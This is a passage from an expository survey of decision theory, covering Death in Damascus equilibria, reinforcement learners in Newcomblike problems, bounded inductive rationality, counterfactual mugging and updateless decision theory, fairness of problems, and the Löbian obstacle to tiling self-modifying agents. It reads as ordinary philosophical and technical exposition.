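Suppose Ann starts with a credence of 0.2 that she will go to Aleppo, and k is 100. Going is then worth 70 and staying is worth 20, so the status quo is worth 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 20, or 30. Going is better than this by 40, so her new credence that she will go is (20 + 40) / 140, or about 0.43. The next three steps take it to 0.442, 0.447 and 0.449, approaching 0.45. If k is 10, she overreacts, and her credence jumps to 0.84, drops to 0.11, rises to 0.87 and never settles. Armendt explains that continuous revision is sure to settle in Death in Damascus, while revision in separate steps may need to become more cautious over time.

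Arntzenius holds that a rational person must be in such an equilibrium, because she should never be able to foresee regretting her decision. He adapts an example from Andy Egan. Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing it is worth 10 to him if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing it is worth 0. His credence that he is a psychopath is only 0.01, so pressing is worth 8.9. But he thinks there is a 90 percent chance that he is a psychopath if he presses the button, and no chance if he does not. So pressing is worth −89 once he is sure that he will press, and 10 once he is sure that he will not.

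Pressing and not pressing are equally good when Johnny's credence that he is a psychopath is 1/11, which requires a credence of 10/99, or about 0.10, that he will press. Arntzenius gives slightly different figures, but at his credences pressing would still be worth 1 more than not pressing.

Egan took such cases to refute CDT, because it seems irrational to do what one confidently expects to cause the worse outcome. Armendt replies, about a similar example, that CDT favours the dangerous act only while the agent thinks it is probably safe. When leaning towards the act changes that belief, CDT favours refraining. So the intuition that she should refrain agrees with CDT after one step of deliberation. But the intuition gives no reason to stop there, since after another step the dangerous act looks better again. Armendt's reply is a good answer to the charge that CDT recommends an act the agent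 expects to be harmful, but it leaves open what she should finally do.

### What to do at the equilibrium

When Ann's credence in going is 0.45, she has no reason to prefer either city, but she still has to be in one of them tomorrow. *Dicing with death*, a blog post on the problem, concludes that something other than deliberation must break the tie. Under CDT, every way of breaking the tie is equally good, so her credence of 0.45 doesn't mean that she should go with a probability of 45 percent.

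Arntzenius accepts that his theory evaluates an agent's credences about her acts but not the rationality of the acts themselves, and he calls this "odd, to say the least". He takes a mixed decision, which gives each of several acts some probability, to be the credences the agent has in her acts when she finishes deliberating. He prefers this to supposing that she uses a randomising device to choose, since people rarely have one and having one would give them new options. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that in many of these cases the proposal relies on an incorrect calculation of expected utility.

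James Joyce holds that an agent should not act until she has taken account of all the relevant evidence she can get without giving anything up, including evidence from her own deliberation. In Death in Damascus, her deliberation keeps producing such evidence until she reaches the equilibrium. She may then pick either act, though Joyce accepts that she will have grounds to regret whichever she picks.

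Armendt thinks even this requirement goes beyond CDT. Thinking takes time, so it can be rational to stop early and do whatever looks best then. If Ann has to act when her credence in going is 0.2, she should go, and if it is 0.6, she should stay. Armendt advises picking an option as soon as one sees that the deliberation is going in circles, since the equilibrium can be very hard to calculate. Each recommendation fits Ann's credences when she acts, but her choice then depends on when she happened to stop thinking, which is not a good reason to choose either city.

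Schwarz wants decision theory to provide instructions for building an ideal agent, so he thinks it should also cover cases in which no option is ratifiable. In his example, Death predicts correctly only 60 percent of the time, but Death's sister will kill Ann at once if Ann ends up unsure what she will do. Ann apparently ought to commit to one city, which gives her a 40 percent chance of survival, even though neither city is ratifiable. If she deliberated until she reached the equilibrium, she would be unsure, and Death's sister would kill her. Arntzenius's proof that an equilibrium always exists does not cover every case like this. The proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, as the construction of a logical inductor does, so it requires the agent's revised credences to vary continuously with her current ones. Arntzenius therefore excludes predictors who respond abruptly to whether the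 agent is completely certain.

Arif Ahmed proposed a version in which a merchant offers to toss a coin that Death cannot predict and let the result decide where Ann goes. Suppose the merchant charges 1. With the coin, Ann has an even chance of surviving and an even chance of having to travel, so the offer is worth 50 − 5 − 1, or 44. By the causal formula, staying and going are worth 45 each at the equilibrium, and at any other credence one of them is worth more than 45. A causal decision theorist will therefore refuse the coin, even though half the people who buy it survive and everyone who refuses it dies.

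A defender of CDT can correctly say that anyone who refused the coin would have been safer going to the other city than using the coin. But nobody who follows this reasoning ends up in the safe city, because Death has predicted where it will lead them.

### Learners whose policy affects their rewards

An agent might avoid these calculations by trying each option and keeping track of the results. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies programs that learn this way when the environment responds to their general behaviour as well as to each act. In one example, if a self-driving car drives carefully on randomly chosen days and other drivers do not know which days, careful driving may prove best. But if drivers know that cars of this type are always careful, they may cut in front of the cars.

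In each round, the learner is in one of finitely many states, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another state. Its policy gives the probability that it takes each action in each state. The reward and the next state may depend on the policy as well as on the action. The learner estimates the value of each action in each state, updates these estimates from experience, and increasingly takes the action with the highest estimate.

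Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem has a single state. If the policy one-boxes with probability q, the average reward is 10q for one-boxing and 10q + 5 for two-boxing. The policy's overall average reward is then 5 + 5q, so the best policy is to always one-box, which earns 10. But two-boxing earns 5 more whatever q is. A learner that keeps trying both actions will learn this and shift towards two-boxing, until it earns only 5.

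Three of their theorems generalise this result:

- Suppose that the probability of taking an action whose estimate is at or near the top tends to 1, and that if the policy converges, the estimates become accurate for the policy it converges to. Then any policy the learner converges to is strongly ratifiable in the states it visits infinitely often. This means that every action the policy ever takes there has the highest expected reward, given that policy.
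- If the estimates need to become accurate only for actions that the learner tries infinitely often in a given state, the limit may be only weakly ratifiable. The actions it takes must be equally good, but an action it has stopped trying could be better. Always one-boxing is weakly ratifiable, so this theorem does not exclude it.
- If rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, at least one strongly ratifiable policy exists.

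A learner may nevertheless fail to converge to a ratifiable policy. In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, Death knows the learner's probabilities but not which city it will pick, and travel is free. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to pick each city half the time. An epsilon-greedy learner usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally takes another, less and less often over time. It therefore picks one city in most rounds and cannot converge to an even mixture. If it mostly stays in Damascus, Death will usually be there, and the learner's estimate for Damascus falls until it is lower than the estimate for Aleppo. The learner then mostly goes to Aleppo, and the same thing happens there.

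Some learners can mix their actions. A softmax learner gives every action some probability and favours those with higher estimated values. This preference strengthens as a parameter called the temperature falls. In simulations of a lopsided Death in Damascus, the learner reliably reached the ratifiable mixture of picking Aleppo two-thirds of the time if the temperature fell slowly enough.

Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three actions whose only strongly ratifiable policy is to take each action a third of the time. But near that policy, taking an action more often raises its reward, so any slight preference grows. They proved that on this problem, a slowly cooling softmax learner that keeps trying every action will, with probability 1, never settle on a policy. In their experiments with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a loss subtracts ten times as much reward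 as a win adds, epsilon-greedy learners switched from one action to another in longer and longer cycles.

The proportion of rounds in which a learner takes each action might settle even if its policy never does. Bell and colleagues studied one-state problems and learners that almost always take the action they currently estimate to be best. They proved that if the proportions settle, every action with a positive long-run proportion must give the same reward as the others when the learner always takes it. In Ann's version of Death in Damascus, always staying gives a reward of 0 and always going gives −10. So if such a learner's proportions settle, it must choose the same city in almost all rounds. It cannot settle into going to Aleppo in 45 percent of rounds, although that mixture would be strongly ratifiable if Death knew only the learner's probabilities.

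### An offer that depends on the agent's own program

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, take a different approach to learning. They start from a problem called the Simplified Adversarial Offer, in which an artificial agent chooses between a safe option that pays 0.5 and a risky one. The risky option pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option in this same problem, and 0 otherwise.

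Suppose the program is deterministic and the agent knows every logical truth, including what its program will choose. If it knows it will choose the safe option, it knows the risky one is worth 1, so it should choose that instead. If it knows it will choose the risky option, it knows that option is worth 0, so it should choose the safe one. No such agent can always choose what it knows to be best. Ann could reach an equilibrium by being unsure what she would do, but this agent cannot be unsure about its own program.

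Oesterheld and colleagues therefore drop the assumption that agents know all logical truths and ask what an agent should learn to do over an endless series of decisions. In each round, the agent chooses an option, states an estimate of its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory uses only the rewards the agent receives and doesn't assign rewards to options the agent didn't take.

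The agent considers a class of hypotheses, such as all those that a computer can calculate within some time limit. For each decision, a hypothesis supplies a recommended option and a promise, which is a number between 0 and 1 for the reward from following the recommendation. A hypothesis outpromises the agent in a round if its promise is higher than the agent's estimate. The agent tests a hypothesis by taking the option it recommends, and adds up the results:

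Record of a hypothesis = sum over its tests of (reward received − reward promised)

A boundedly rational inductive agent must meet two conditions:

- It does not overestimate. Over many rounds, the average of its estimates may not exceed the average of its rewards, except by an amount that tends to 0.
- It covers every hypothesis in the class. Either the hypothesis outpromises the agent in only finitely many rounds, or its record falls without limit over the rounds in which it does so.

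An agent could easily meet either condition alone. It would never overestimate if it always gave an estimate of 0, and no hypothesis could outpromise it if it always gave an estimate of 1. To meet both, it has to give high estimates and actually receive the rewards.

In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, one hypothesis always recommends the safe option and promises 0.5. Its promise is exactly right in every test, so its record stays at 0. The second condition lets it outpromise the agent only finitely many times, so the agent's estimate must be at least 0.5 in all but finitely many rounds. The first condition then requires the agent's average reward to be at least 0.5 in the limit. Because the risky option gives a reward of 0 whenever the agent takes it, the proportion of rounds in which the agent takes the safe option must tend to 1.

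Another hypothesis might always recommend the risky option and promise 1. As long as its promises exceed the agent's estimates, the agent has to keep testing it, and each test lowers the hypothesis's record by 1. These tests can become increasingly rare, so they need not reduce the agent's average reward in the long run.

The theory also covers computational uncertainty. Suppose that in each round the agent chooses between a known sum and a payment equal to a distant binary digit of pi. If it cannot predict these digits better than chance, it learns to choose the digit when the known sum is below 0.5 and the sum when it is above 0.5.

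### Whether such an agent can exist

Oesterheld and colleagues construct an agent that holds an auction among hypotheses in each round. Each hypothesis has an account that limits how much it can bid. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice and estimate, pays the amount it promised from its account, and receives the reward, so a hypothesis that keeps promising more than it receives runs out of money.

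Each account also receives a small allowance, so that every hypothesis eventually gets another chance. For example, hypothesis i might receive 1/(n × i²) in round n. Each hypothesis's allowance then grows without limit over time, but the total allowance per round tends to 0. The agent's total overestimation cannot exceed the total allowance so far, which is only about 24 after a million rounds. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, no such agent can run within the same time limit as its hypotheses.

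As with logical inductors, the guarantees concern only the long run. They also allow very different behaviour when two of these agents play each other. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, one pair can come to cooperate almost all the time and average nearly 2 each, while another pair that meets the same conditions can average barely more than 1.

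In Newcomb's problem, Oesterheld and colleagues' agent learns to one-box, while Bell and colleagues' persistent experimenters can converge only to two-boxing. The results differ because the predictors know different things. In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor knows only how likely the learner is to take both boxes, so a learner that nearly always one-boxes will usually find the opaque box full when it tries taking both, and will get more money than by one-boxing. In the version that Oesterheld and colleagues have in mind, the predictor foresees every choice, including the experiments, so the agent finds the opaque box empty whenever it takes both. By the same reasoning, their agent would learn to stay in Damascus if Death foresaw every choice, since staying would always yield 0 and going would always yield −10.

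EDT recommends these choices, and a causal decision theorist can object that the theory assumes what it should prove. An agent that takes the safe option in the adversarial offer gets 0.5 when the risky one would have yielded 1. Oesterheld and colleagues leave that comparison out to avoid relying on claims about untaken options. They point out that a deterministic agent cannot keep such regrets low in this problem, since whichever option it takes, the other would have yielded 0.5 more. They also consider it implausible to require rational agents to randomise to reduce regret, because this can lower their reward. Their theory therefore suits someone who cares about the rewards an agent actually collects, but it will not persuade a two-boxer who thinks a choice can be right even when agents who make it predictably end up with less.

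## Decision rules that recommend their own replacement

A two-boxer can believe her choice is right and still wish she were someone who would choose differently. If a predictor who is right 95 percent of the time will examine Ann tomorrow, causal decision theory (CDT) gives her reason to pay up to $899,000 tonight to become a one-boxer.

Although evidential decision theory (EDT) also one-boxes, CDT does not recommend that she adopt it. CDT evaluates a change of rule by what the change will cause, and a change made tonight can affect only later predictions.

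### What a causal decision theorist would become

Soares and Fallenstein worked out which rule CDT would have an agent adopt at time t. The rule is to always do, from then on, what would have been best according to the causal relations at t. Suppose Ann adopts this rule on Monday night. One predictor examined her on Sunday, another will examine her on Tuesday, and she will open both sets of boxes on Wednesday.

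| Ann's rule | Boxes filled after Sunday's examination | Boxes filled after Tuesday's examination |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Take both | Take both |
| Rule adopted on Monday | Take both | Take one |
| EDT | Take one | Take one |

On Monday, Sunday's opaque box is already full or empty. A disposition to leave behind the $1,000 offered with it would cost her that money and gain her nothing, so she has no reason to acquire it.

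The new rule is more stable than CDT because it always judges acts by what the agent could affect on Monday, whereas CDT judges each act by what she can still affect when she acts. But there is nothing special about Monday. If Ann had thought about this on Saturday, she would take one box in both cases. Two people with the same beliefs and values could therefore choose differently on Wednesday only because they reflected on different days.

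Soares and Fallenstein also describe a way to exploit such an agent, which they call Retro Blackmail. A researcher has a copy of a wealthy AI system's original source code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the system $150 million each unless the system pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident, from reading the code, that the system will pay. Before he decides, the system can modify itself so that it would refuse to pay.

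By causal reasoning, the system should not take the chance to modify itself. The researcher's prediction depends on the original code, so nothing the system does now can affect that prediction. If he is going to release the virus, a modified system will lose $150 million and an unmodified one only $100 million. The researcher can foresee this reasoning, so he releases the virus. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that the system might even pay $49 million to avoid the modification. Every rule the system would adopt by following CDT has the same weakness, because the original code predates any change the system could make.

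### The counterfactual mugging

In these cases the agent's options look different later because she can affect less by then. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) describes a case in which learning a fact is enough to reverse an agent's preference. A perfect predictor, usually called Omega, flips a fair coin. On tails it asks Ann for $100. On heads it pays her $10,000 if she would have paid on tails. Omega is honest, and Ann will never meet it again.

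By her prior, being someone who pays on tails is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and being someone who refuses is worth nothing. If Ann had known about the game beforehand, she could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if she refused. But Nesov stipulated that she first hears of it after the coin has landed tails. Her credence in heads is now 0, so paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0.

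CDT and EDT both recommend that Ann refuse. Paying will not cause Omega to give her anything, and given that the coin landed tails, it is not evidence that she will receive anything either. Yet before the toss both theories would have favoured committing to pay, although CDT would have done so only if Omega had not yet made its prediction. CDT would still recommend refusing if Omega waited to make its prediction until Ann had seen the coin, because the prediction matters only if the coin landed heads, and she knows that it did not. So CDT's change of verdict does not depend on the prediction already being in the past. Her values have not changed and she has not misread the evidence. She has only conditionalized on tails and chosen using her new credences.

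(This assumes that Ann does not suspect she is a simulation that Omega is running to make its prediction. If she did, paying might cause the real Ann to receive $10,000, and CDT could favour it.)

Good's theorem about free information does not apply here, because the payoff on heads depends on what she would do if she learned that the coin had landed tails. If she could authorise the payment before looking at the coin, her expected gain would be $4,950. If she has to look first, she will refuse to pay, so her expected gain is zero. Before the toss, she should therefore pay up to $4,950 to avoid finding out how the coin lands.

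An evidential decision theorist can lose much more than this. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, an AI system thinks there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and perfectly predicts whether the system would pay him $100 million if it received a certain message. He sends the message if there is no scandal and the system would pay, or if there is a scandal and it would refuse. In the message, he explains all this and asks for the money.

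Once the message arrives, paying is evidence against a scandal and refusing is evidence for one. EDT therefore favours losing $100 million over losing $150 million, so the system pays. The comparison is very different before the researcher investigates.

Expected loss if it would pay = 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million

Expected loss if it would refuse = 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

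At that point, EDT would recommend that the system spend up to $99.6 million to become one that refuses to pay the researcher. Being willing to pay does nothing to prevent a scandal and only leads the researcher to send the message when there is no scandal.

Most people find it harder to accept that Ann should hand over $100 in the mugging. A reader of Nesov's post offered a more familiar case. Two $100 lottery tickets are left, and one of them will win $10,000. While you are out, your neighbour Bob buys one for you with his own money, and it loses. Many people would feel that they owed Bob $100, since the ticket was worth $5,000 on average when he bought it. Other readers pointed out that people have reasons to repay a neighbour that do not apply to Omega, such as keeping his friendship and encouraging him to do the same again. The comparison also leaves out the prediction, because nothing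 in it makes Bob's handing over a winning ticket depend on whether you would have repaid him for a losing one.

In a symmetric version of the mugging, Omega asks Ann for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays her $10,000 if she would have paid had it landed the other way. People who would pay on both sides always finish $9,900 ahead, and people who would refuse on both sides always get nothing. This is a good argument against refusing, but a weaker one against updating. An evidential decision theorist who updates on seeing tails might still pay, because paying is evidence that she would also have paid on heads.

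### Choosing a response by the prior

Updateless decision theory (UDT) removes the conflict by having the agent evaluate her response from the prior even after she has made an observation. Wei Dai first set it out in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) for a computer program that must return an output when given all its memories and sensory data as input. The program compares what would follow, everywhere in the world, from each output it could return on that input.

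The change is easiest to see next to the evidential formula. Let Cr be the agent's prior and w a complete course of events.

EDT's value for act a after observing o = sum over w of Cr(w | I observe o and do a) × U(w)

UDT 1.0's value for response a to o = sum over w of Cr(w | I would respond to o with a) × U(w)

The agent still uses the observation to tell which response she has to choose, but she does not use it to rule out the branches in which she would have observed something else. In the mugging, she values paying in response to tails at $4,950, whether or not she has seen the coin. Once she has seen it, she knows it landed tails, and she will say so if someone asks her and rewards her for a true answer in each branch.

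*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) gives a more general formula. It replaces a conditional credence with a "mathematical intuition", a function that gives the probability of each course of events if the program returned a given output on a given input. The formula does not specify how the program should arrive at these probabilities.

An agent who never rules anything out can still respond sensibly to evidence. Dai illustrated this with an urn of five red and five white balls. A program draws them one at a time and predicts the colour of each, and a strictly proper rule scores its predictions. If the first two balls are red, the program's best response is to assign a probability of 3/8 to the third being red, as conditionalization would. Histories that began with a white ball still have positive probability in the calculation, but their scores do not depend on what the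 program predicts after two reds. They therefore add the same amount to the value of every response and do not change which is best. This method and conditionalization give different results only when a response in one branch affects the payoff in another, as in the mugging.

A UDT agent also imagines her decision algorithm giving a different output wherever anyone runs or predicts it, whereas a CDT agent imagines a change only in her own physical act. Two identical UDT programs in a prisoner's dilemma will therefore cooperate, since neither can suppose that it defects and the other doesn't. The same reasoning protects an agent from Retro Blackmail. Soares and Fallenstein note that a version of CDT that chose policies in advance would still pay the researcher, because it would treat his prediction as something it could not affect. If the system instead supposes that its algorithm refuses,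 then the algorithm in the stolen code refuses too, and the researcher has no reason to release the virus.

Such suppositions are hard to make precise. If a program is deterministic and will in fact return "pay", supposing that it returns "refuse" on the same input is a contradiction, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. Soares and Fallenstein show how this can go wrong in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. Suppose another program always chooses Low, which scores 1, though it could have scored 2 with Medium or 3 with High. A method that searches for proofs of what each choice would lead to can prove that the program does not choose Medium, and therefore that if the program chooses Medium, it scores 3. If the method evaluates Medium before High, it will select Medium as the best choice.

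They explain that this does not happen when the method evaluates its own choices, but they know of no satisfactory general way to evaluate outputs an algorithm will not give. UDT therefore has a clear answer to the mugging, where the problem states what Omega will do in each case, but it has no complete procedure for problems where the agent must work that out.

### Choosing a whole policy

Dai later found that his theory could also fail because it chose each response separately. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, illustrate this fault with an agent that presses either a red or a green button. The experimenter then erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is its second turn, and asks it to press a button again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout.

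The agent should press green twice. But the two turns involve different observations, so UDT 1.0 treats them as separate choices. Let q be the agent's prior credence that it presses green on the other turn, and suppose it regards the two responses as independent.

Value of green = 10q

Value of red = 5 × (1 − q)

Red is better whenever q is below 1/3, so an agent that expects to press red on the other turn will press red on this one. If it reasons the same way on both turns, it gets $5 and its expectation is correct. If the experimenter did not say which turn it was, the agent would observe the same thing on both turns, so a single response would determine both presses, and the agent would press green.

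Dai's remedy, UDT 1.1, is to evaluate whole policies.

UDT 1.1's value for policy π = sum over w of Cr(w | my policy is π) × U(w)

The agent has four possible policies. Always pressing green is worth $10, always pressing red is worth $5, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing. The agent picks the first and then does what that policy prescribes for the current turn. As McAllister points out, once the agent has found the best policy, it doesn't need to calculate any more expected utilities. It only has to look up its response to each observation.

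This gets the right answer but requires a lot of computation. With two possible acts and ten possible observations, there are 1,024 policies to compare. With a hundred observations, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Demski and colleagues think it unrealistic to build a powerful agent that settles everything in one such calculation, and they still see promise in UDT 1.0 for situations without coordination problems.

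### Whether being irrational can pay

UDT agents pay in the mugging and refuse the blackmailers, so they don't need to commit themselves beforehand. Demski and colleagues think this counts in favour of UDT, since a decision theory that recommends switching to another is in some sense inconsistent. Causal decision theorists reply that the recommendation may reflect the situation more than the theory. Gibbard and Harper argued in 1978 that if someone good at predicting behaviour rewards irrationality, irrational people will do well.

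Schwarz makes a similar reply in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He criticizes functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which the agent considers what would be true if her decision theory recommended one act or another. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the victim is certain that nothing like this will happen to her again. Under functional decision theory, she should refuse, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane, because she is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be.

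Defenders point out that people who follow their theory end up with more. Schwarz answers that this depends on how one counts. If we compare people who face the same blackmail demand, those who pay lose $1 and those who refuse are ruined. Those who refuse come out ahead only if we also count the occasions when nobody tried to blackmail them. Similarly, among people whom Omega asks for $100, those who refuse are $100 better off, but those who pay do better on average over both outcomes of the coin toss. Schwarz agrees that an engineer who wants an agent to do well over its whole life should count in the second way, but he does not think this shows which act is right for someone who already faces the demand.

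He adds that the engineer could instead leave CDT alone and change what the agent cares about. If the agent is proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in, CDT will recommend refusing, and a blackmailer who knows this will not threaten it. If each of two identical prisoners cares as much about the other's sentence as about her own, CDT will recommend that both stay silent. This would not make the agent take one box in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that such problems practically never arise. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* makes a related suggestion about people. It keeps the advice of updateless theories but explains it as cooperation with one's past self, not as a theory of rational choice. On this view, Ann might have a reason to pay Omega even though CDT is right about what would be best for her.

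Paying can also be the wrong policy by the updateless agent's own standard. One of Nesov's readers invented No-mega, who pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose Ann assigns a prior probability of p to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to meeting Omega.

Value of being someone who pays Omega = (1 − p) × $4,950

Value of being someone who refuses = p × $10,000

Paying is the better policy only if p is below about 0.33. If Ann initially thinks Omega and No-mega are equally likely, she should refuse, even when Omega is standing in front of her and she knows that No-mega will never come. Some readers replied that we are meant to take Omega's existence as given. But then the prior includes something Ann learned only when Omega appeared, and it is unclear why it should include that and not the result of the toss. The figure of $4,950 is correct for a prior that takes the game for granted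 and leaves the coin open, but UDT does not require that prior.

### Fair problems

Almost any rule will recommend its own replacement if someone threatens the people who follow it, and this is hardly a fault in the rule. It can be just as uninformative when a rule recommends keeping itself, since an agent that values following CDT above any sum of money will keep CDT whatever the predictor offers.

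Yudkowsky answered by considering only fair problems, in which payoffs depend on what an agent does and not on how it decides. Demski and colleagues say it would be fair to punish agents for walking east, because any agent can walk in another direction, but unfair to punish them for running on one kind of processor or being written in C++. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard, because the predictor fills the box for anyone it expects to take only that box, including someone who does so out of habit or superstition. So the predictor rewards one-boxing, not irrationality as such, and the causal theorist needs a separate argument that one-boxing is irrational.

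This sense of fairness also rules out one of Schwarz's examples. He imagines someone who offers good options to followers of CDT and bad ones to followers of functional decision theory, so an engineer should build an agent that follows CDT. If this person looks only at which theory people follow and not at how they behave, the example is unfair and isn't evidence against either theory. No-mega, by contrast, pays people for how they would behave, so he is as fair as Omega.

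Decision theories differ on which behaviour may affect the payoff in a fair problem. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* distinguishes an agent's behaviour given the observations it actually makes from its behaviour given any observation it might have made. On updateless theories, a problem is fair if the payoff depends on either kind. On an updateful theory that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, the payoff may depend only on the first kind. Causal decision theorists are stricter still. Schwarz explains that they can deny that even Newcomb's problem is fair, because the payoff depends partly on what is in the opaque box, which the agent cannot control.

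| Standard of fairness | The million in Newcomb's problem | The $10,000 in the mugging |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Unfair | Unfair |
| Behaviour given actual observations | Fair | Unfair |
| Behaviour given any observation | Fair | Fair |

If the coin lands heads, whether Ann gets $10,000 depends on what she would have done on tails, which she never saw. Someone who thinks that only her response to what she has seen should count will think this is no fairer than paying her for being written in C++. Schwarz concludes that there is no independent standard by which functional decision theory always outperforms its rivals on fair problems. He says EDT would often do better if fairness allowed the payoff to depend on whatever an act is evidence for.

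An updateless theorist can reply that her standard covers more problems than the other two and still excludes payments for a way of thinking. This is a good reason for someone designing an agent before the coin is tossed to adopt the standard, because the agent might end up in either branch and the designer cares about both. The reason is weaker for Ann once she has seen tails. She can agree that Omega treats everyone alike and still ask why a payment she now knows she will not get should affect what she does with her $100.

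## Whether an agent can endorse its own future decisions

A designer who builds an updateless agent before the coin toss also wants it to stay updateless afterwards. If the agent can edit its own program, it will stay updateless only if it never prefers a different version of itself. A CDT agent would prefer a different version on the night before Newcomb's problem, while a UDT agent seems not to, because it has no need to commit itself beforehand. But this argument is informal, and an agent that can edit itself has to reach the same conclusion by its own reasoning.

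Demski and colleagues define the question in terms of trust. An agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when given the chance. Whether it has this trust depends on which modifications it could make. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them never prefers to remove them, so they repeat over time like tiles across a floor. A desirable property rarely tiles alone. For example, if an agent keeps its goals only because it reasons carefully about the effects of changing them, its careful reasoning must tile too.

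### Agents that act only on proofs

The early work on tiling was about agents that act only when they can prove that doing so is safe. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied such agents in a 2013 draft. According to the announcement *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, they aimed to model agents that approve the construction of highly similar agents.

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* reduces the problem to asking a computer program X whether it would like some chocolate and whether, after reading the source code of another program Y, it accepts Y as its successor. X should accept the chocolate, and so should every successor it accepts, every successor those programs accept, and so on. The chocolate stands for whatever behaviour the designer wants to preserve.

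*Working through a small tiling result* (2025) shows how a natural design fails. A program counts as good if it accepts the chocolate and so does every program in any chain of accepted successors that starts with it. The design is a program X that accepts the chocolate, and accepts a successor Y if and only if a formal theory T, such as Peano arithmetic, proves that Y is good. If T proves only truths, X is good, because every successor it accepts is good. But T cannot prove that X is good, so X would reject a copy of itself as a successor.

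The reason is Löb's theorem, which applies to any theory that contains enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs:

If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.

So unless T can already prove P, it cannot prove that its own proofs of P would be reliable. To prove the theorem, suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P". Gödel's method gives a sentence L that T proves is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P".

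1. If T proves L, then T also proves that it proves L, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation. Together with L, this gives a proof of P.
2. T can carry out that reasoning itself, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves P".
3. Combining this with the starting assumption, T proves "if T proves L, then P".
4. That sentence is equivalent to L, so T proves L. By the first step, T proves P.

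Now suppose that T could prove that X is good.

1. A good program accepts only good successors, and X accepts Y whenever T proves that Y is good. So for every program Y, T would prove "if T proves that Y is good, then Y is good".
2. Let R be a program that refuses the chocolate. T would prove "if T proves that R is good, then R is good".
3. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that R is good.
4. But T can also prove that R refuses the chocolate and is therefore not good, so T would contradict itself.

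So if T is consistent, T cannot prove that X is good, and X will therefore reject an exact copy of itself. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this inability to establish trust by proof the Löbian obstacle. X could approve a successor that used a weaker theory if T could prove that theory reliable. But that successor could approve only programs that used an even weaker theory, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

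### Trust without prediction

X can still approve some programs by checking what they will do. For example, if a program always accepts the chocolate and rejects every successor, T can prove that the program is good. But an agent usually wants a successor, or a later version of itself, because the successor will know more or think better. If the agent could already work out everything its successor would do, it would gain little by having one.

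Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore proposed the Vingean principle, which they named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. A theory of tiling should allow for an agent that cannot predict what its successor will do and has to trust it on more general grounds. X has such grounds, since it could reason that its successor will act only on proofs, whichever actions those proofs support. But Löb's theorem prevents X from concluding that those actions will therefore be safe.

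*Working through a small tiling result* avoids the obstacle by changing what X has to prove. A program is certified if it accepts the chocolate and, for each successor it accepts, T proves that the successor is certified. The definition refers to itself only inside the phrase "T proves", which Gödel's method allows. A new program, X′, accepts Y if and only if T proves that Y is certified. For X′ to accept a copy of itself, T must prove that whenever T proves a successor certified, T proves that successor certified. This is trivial, so X′ accepts the copy. It also accepts X and every program that X would have accepted.

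The change does not give X′ any new trust in T. Only someone who already trusts T's proofs can infer from a program's certification that all its successors will accept the chocolate. X′ also rejects some programs that seem just as safe, such as one that accepts Y if T proves that T proves that Y is certified. X′ could approve this program only if T could show that whenever it proves that such a proof exists, the proof does exist, and Löb's theorem prevents this too. *Working through a small tiling result* calls the method brittle and notes that someone had proposed it thirteen years earlier.

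Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent can expect its confident beliefs to be mostly true without being confident of any particular claim. Garrabrant and colleagues later proved that logical inductors come to trust their later credences in this way. But an agent that trusts its later beliefs may still not trust its later choices, and Armstrong did not prove that any agent would tile.

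### Updateless agents with no reason to change

Demski and colleagues prove such results for agents that maximize expected utility under their prior. They represent a policy as a table with one response for each observation. Some acts are self-modifying, meaning they change responses elsewhere in the table. Each self-modifying act has a harmless counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the table unchanged. In their example, a robot can alter its circuits with a soldering iron or only pretend to.

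Suppose the robot chooses a route in the morning and decides in the evening whether to recharge or keep working. It values the combinations as follows.

| | Recharge in the evening | Work in the evening |
|---|---|---|
| Go north in the morning | 8 | 5 |
| Go south in the morning | 6 | 4 |

In the morning, the robot can also go north while soldering its circuits so that it must recharge in the evening. Its effective policy describes what it ends up doing. To construct this policy, we replace the modification with its harmless counterpart and write the forced response into the table. Here, the effective policy is to go north and pretend to solder in the morning, then recharge in the evening. This policy is well defined only if modifications always work and do not undo one another in an endless loop.

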